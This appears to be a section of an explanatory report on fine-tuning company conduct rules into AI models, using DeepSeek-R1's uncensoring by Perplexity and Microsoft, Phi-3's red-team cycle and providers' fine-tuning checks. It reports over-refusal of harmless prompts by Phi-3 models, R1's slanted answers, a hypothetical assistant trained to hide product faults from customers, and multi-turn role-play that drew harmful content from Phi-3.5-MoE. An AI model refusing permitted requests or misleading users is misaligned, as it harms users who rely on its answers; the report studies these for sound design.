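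Perplexity does not name a training method in the model card for *R1 1776*, its version of DeepSeek-R1. The news report *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives more detail. Human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to find text about them. The classifier flagged 40,000 prompts as sensitive. Perplexity then fine-tuned the model on curated questions and answers, which is SFT. To test the result, it collected more than 1,000 examples in several languages and had human annotators and LLM judges check for evasive or sanitised answers.

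Microsoft published more about its version, MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, report training on roughly 350,000 examples about blocked topics. They collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated these, and had R1 and Microsoft's own models generate reasoning and answers. Another 110,000 examples, about a quarter of the total, came from the public SFT data for Tulu 3, an open model. These covered safety and requests that a model should decline, so the retraining tightened the rules in those areas while loosening the ones on blocked topics.

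Although R1 was censored, it could write the uncensored answers because it didn't refuse every time. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 test prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times R1's rate, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. Microsoft could have sampled R1 repeatedly and discarded the refusals, but it doesn't explain how it chose the answers.

R1 1776 answered 99.1% of the same prompts, so the two retrained models' totals differed by about seven prompts. An internal LLM judge scored MAI-DS-R1's answers 1.3 times as high for relevance as R1 1776's. On 320 queries from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. Its scores for reasoning and general knowledge matched R1's.

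These tests don't measure whether the new answers are accurate or balanced, and some of R1's answers were slanted. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the pros and cons of population control. R1 praises China's population policies and names no drawbacks, while MAI-DS-R1 lists both sides. Both replies could get full marks on a test that only checks whether the model answered.

In another example, a user asks for three cars that are easy to steal and how to steal them. MAI-DS-R1 first declines to give instructions, but then describes many of the same cars and weaknesses as R1, so refusals also need to be read in full. Microsoft reports no test of harmless requests that look harmful, so the effect of the 110,000 safety examples on over-refusal is unknown.

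### When the company marks its own work

The two cases are good evidence that SFT can change how a very large finished model handles a whole subject. They provide little evidence about whether DPO would have done better, because neither company reports trying it. The companies also don't report testing the original R1 with an instruction to answer freely, which would have shown how much of the change needed training.

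A company also chooses which tests to run and which to publish. Perplexity reported that its retraining had no effect on R1's core reasoning. Microsoft reports in the model card for its own version, *MAI-DS-R1*, that Perplexity's R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft had reason to look for faults because it was promoting a rival model, and it was able to test R1 1776 because Perplexity had released the weights.

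Even the basic facts in such documents can be wrong. In the results summary on the same card, Microsoft states that its model "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, when it evidently means that the model answered them. In a later summary of the training data, Microsoft (2025) states that the data included no text, although the release post describes 460,000 text examples. These mistakes don't cast much doubt on the model itself, but they suggest that readers should compare several documents before relying on one.

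The lack of reports about failed attempts is a bigger gap. A company has little reason to announce that it trained a model on its rules and then went back to putting them in a prompt, so published cases can show that retraining is possible but not how often it works.

### Phi-3 and repeated rounds of repair

An older account from Microsoft describes how to use DPO over several rounds. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) covers three small models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft called its process a "break-fix" cycle:

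1. The training team assembled safety data, partly from public datasets whose answers it had regenerated with GPT-4.
2. It mixed these with general preference data and trained the model with SFT and DPO.
3. It ran automatic tests and picked the most promising versions.
4. A separate group of testers, the AI Red Team, attacked those versions.
5. The weaknesses they found guided the next round of training data.

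The testers played users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried known tricks, such as encoding a request or starting with innocent questions and escalating. When the testers found a weakness, the training team wrote examples for it and used them in SFT or DPO, whichever worked better. Microsoft doesn't report which weaknesses suited which method.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of the testers' prompts. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the training team had used the testers' findings to write new examples, and some of the test may have resembled the training data.

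The models also refused many harmless requests:

| Model | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Llama 3 refused about 6 of the 250 safe prompts, against 31 for Phi-3-medium, and also refused more of the unsafe ones. On these figures it was much better than Phi-3-medium, though Microsoft describes it as slightly better. Red teams search for harmful answers, so a cycle driven by their findings will tend to add refusals. If AutoVia copied the process, it should also ask its testers to find allowed questions that the assistant refuses, and feed those into the next round.

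The cycle didn't prevent all harmful output. Testers later got a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, to produce sexual and violent content and fake news by drawing it into role-play over several messages. This worked in all four languages they tried.

A company could use the Phi-3 routine to retrain a finished model, although Microsoft used it to align its own new models before release. The red team took its categories from Microsoft's written Responsible AI Standard, but these were mostly universal harms such as violence and hate speech rather than rules specific to the company.

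### Few accounts of house rules

There is little public evidence about companies that have trained their own conduct rules into a working assistant. IBM's experiments with its conduct guidelines come closest, but they are research rather than a report from a deployed service. BMW helped build COMPASS, which tests compliance with such rules but does not describe a BMW assistant.

Vendors do promote this use. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a way to get policy-compliant output and argues that prompts "do not change model behavior". Prompts leave the weights unchanged, but they can change the answers, as PolicyAlign's results with the policy in the prompt showed.

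Microsoft's tutorial *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* resembles AutoVia's situation. A fictional outdoor company's assistant is dismissive when hikers ask about dangerous routes. The developer trains GPT-4.1 mini on preferred and rejected replies and measures how many replies have an acceptable tone before and after training. The tutorial is a useful template, but it isn't evidence of how the method performs with real customers because the company is invented.

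Some developers are instead trying to make models better at following rules in a prompt. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a model trained to follow several layers of instructions. If that works well enough, fewer customers will need to train their own rules into a model.

### Training a closed model

A company can sometimes retrain a model without holding its weights, because some providers of closed models train them on a customer's data and host the result. By late 2026, OpenAI was scaling back this service while other providers were expanding it.

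OpenAI offered DPO on its GPT-4.1 models and let customers set β between 0 and 2. Its guide to direct preference optimization recommends running SFT on the preferred answers first. Each preference pair can cover only a one-turn conversation, so AutoVia couldn't use the service to train directly against drift in the fortieth message.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed this service to new customers on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, only organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to start new training, and they will lose that access on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A customer with rules in such a model will then have to train another provider's model or move the rules back into a prompt. Its answer pairs will still be useful, so there is good reason to keep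 them in a form that doesn't depend on one provider.

OpenAI also offered training against a customer's own grader, a form of reinforcement learning close to RLAIF. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives an example that uses a fictional company's written security policy. The model answers a question such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. A program checks the model's verdict, and GPT-4o, with the policy in its prompt, scores the explanation from 0 to 1. The verdict and the explanation each count for half the reward.

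Like IBM's data, this example teaches a model to explain a policy rather than obey it. AutoVia would need a grader that read a customer's question and scored the reply itself. OpenAI also warns that the method can't help a model that never succeeds. If AutoVia's model compared the Vertex with the Trail in every sampled answer, every answer would score zero and training would have no better answers to reinforce. A round of SFT on compliant answers beforehand could lead the model to produce some that score above zero.

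The only model that this service supported was o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. Other providers still offer similar training:

- Microsoft sells fine-tuning through its Foundry platform. Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO there in February, for safety, helpfulness or style. In May, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves.
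- Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to its Bedrock platform in December 2025, with either rules or an AI judge as the grader. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, customers can train on logs of their existing traffic. AutoVia's logs would contain real questions about the Vertex, which synthetic data only imitate.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertises an average accuracy gain of 66% over the base models. That figure measures accuracy on customers' tasks, not compliance with a conduct policy, so it shouldn't influence AutoVia's choice.

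### Providers' checks on the result

When a customer uses reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI automatically screens the training data. After fine-tuning, it tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar process for the GPT-4o generation. Microsoft checks the training data, then holds simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model to look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the decision on whether the model may be deployed.

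These checks protect the provider's layer, at least against severe damage, but they can be unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed even though the same data and settings had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. A company should therefore leave extra time before a planned release in case a check fails.

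The published categories don't include over-refusal, and none is aimed at rules that favour a company over its customers. OpenAI's broad category for advice that violates its policies might catch an extreme case. But a model that AutoVia had trained to play down the Vertex's faults could easily pass, because its answers would contain no hate, violence or sexual content.

### Who sets the rules and who can see them

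That possibility is the main objection to training rules into weights. Suppose AutoVia forbids its assistant to criticise AutoVia's products, and a customer asks what owners of the Vertex complain about most. The assistant could reply that owners love the car, and the customer would have no sign that a rule had shaped the answer.

The company could put the same rule in a system prompt, which customers usually can't read either. But an employee can read a prompt and object to it, an auditor can ask for a copy, and a determined user can sometimes get an assistant to reveal it. Weights contain no such text, so an investigator would have to infer the rule from the model's answers or obtain the policy and the answer pairs from the company.

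Companies can fairly reply that they're entitled to decide how their services behave. Customers don't expect an AutoVia salesperson to recommend the Trail, and they know whose assistant they are using. This is a good defence of the competitor rule, particularly if the assistant openly declines to compare and points to the public ratings, because the customer then knows that information is missing and where to find it.

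That defence is weaker when the rule conceals faults. A customer who is refused an answer can look elsewhere, but one who is falsely reassured has no reason to, and if the question is about brakes, the consequences could be serious. R1's answer on population control had the same defect. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets a business restrict what the model helps with but not turn it against its users. A company's own training could weaken that protection.

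One remedy is to publish the policy, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. A company would find it awkward to publish a ban on mentioning its products' faults, so it might not adopt one. Publication also lets outsiders test an assistant against its stated rules, as COPAL did with three American cities' chatbots.

Publishing the rules shows people who want to provoke a violation exactly which rules to target, and a company may have legitimate reasons to keep some rules private, such as those for spotting fraud. Publication also can't prove that the published rules are the ones in the training data. An auditor would need to see the answer pairs to check that. Even the pairs wouldn't reveal behavior that nobody intended. If training had taught AutoVia's assistant to turn away customers choosing between a Vertex and a Summit, an auditor would have to question the model to find out.
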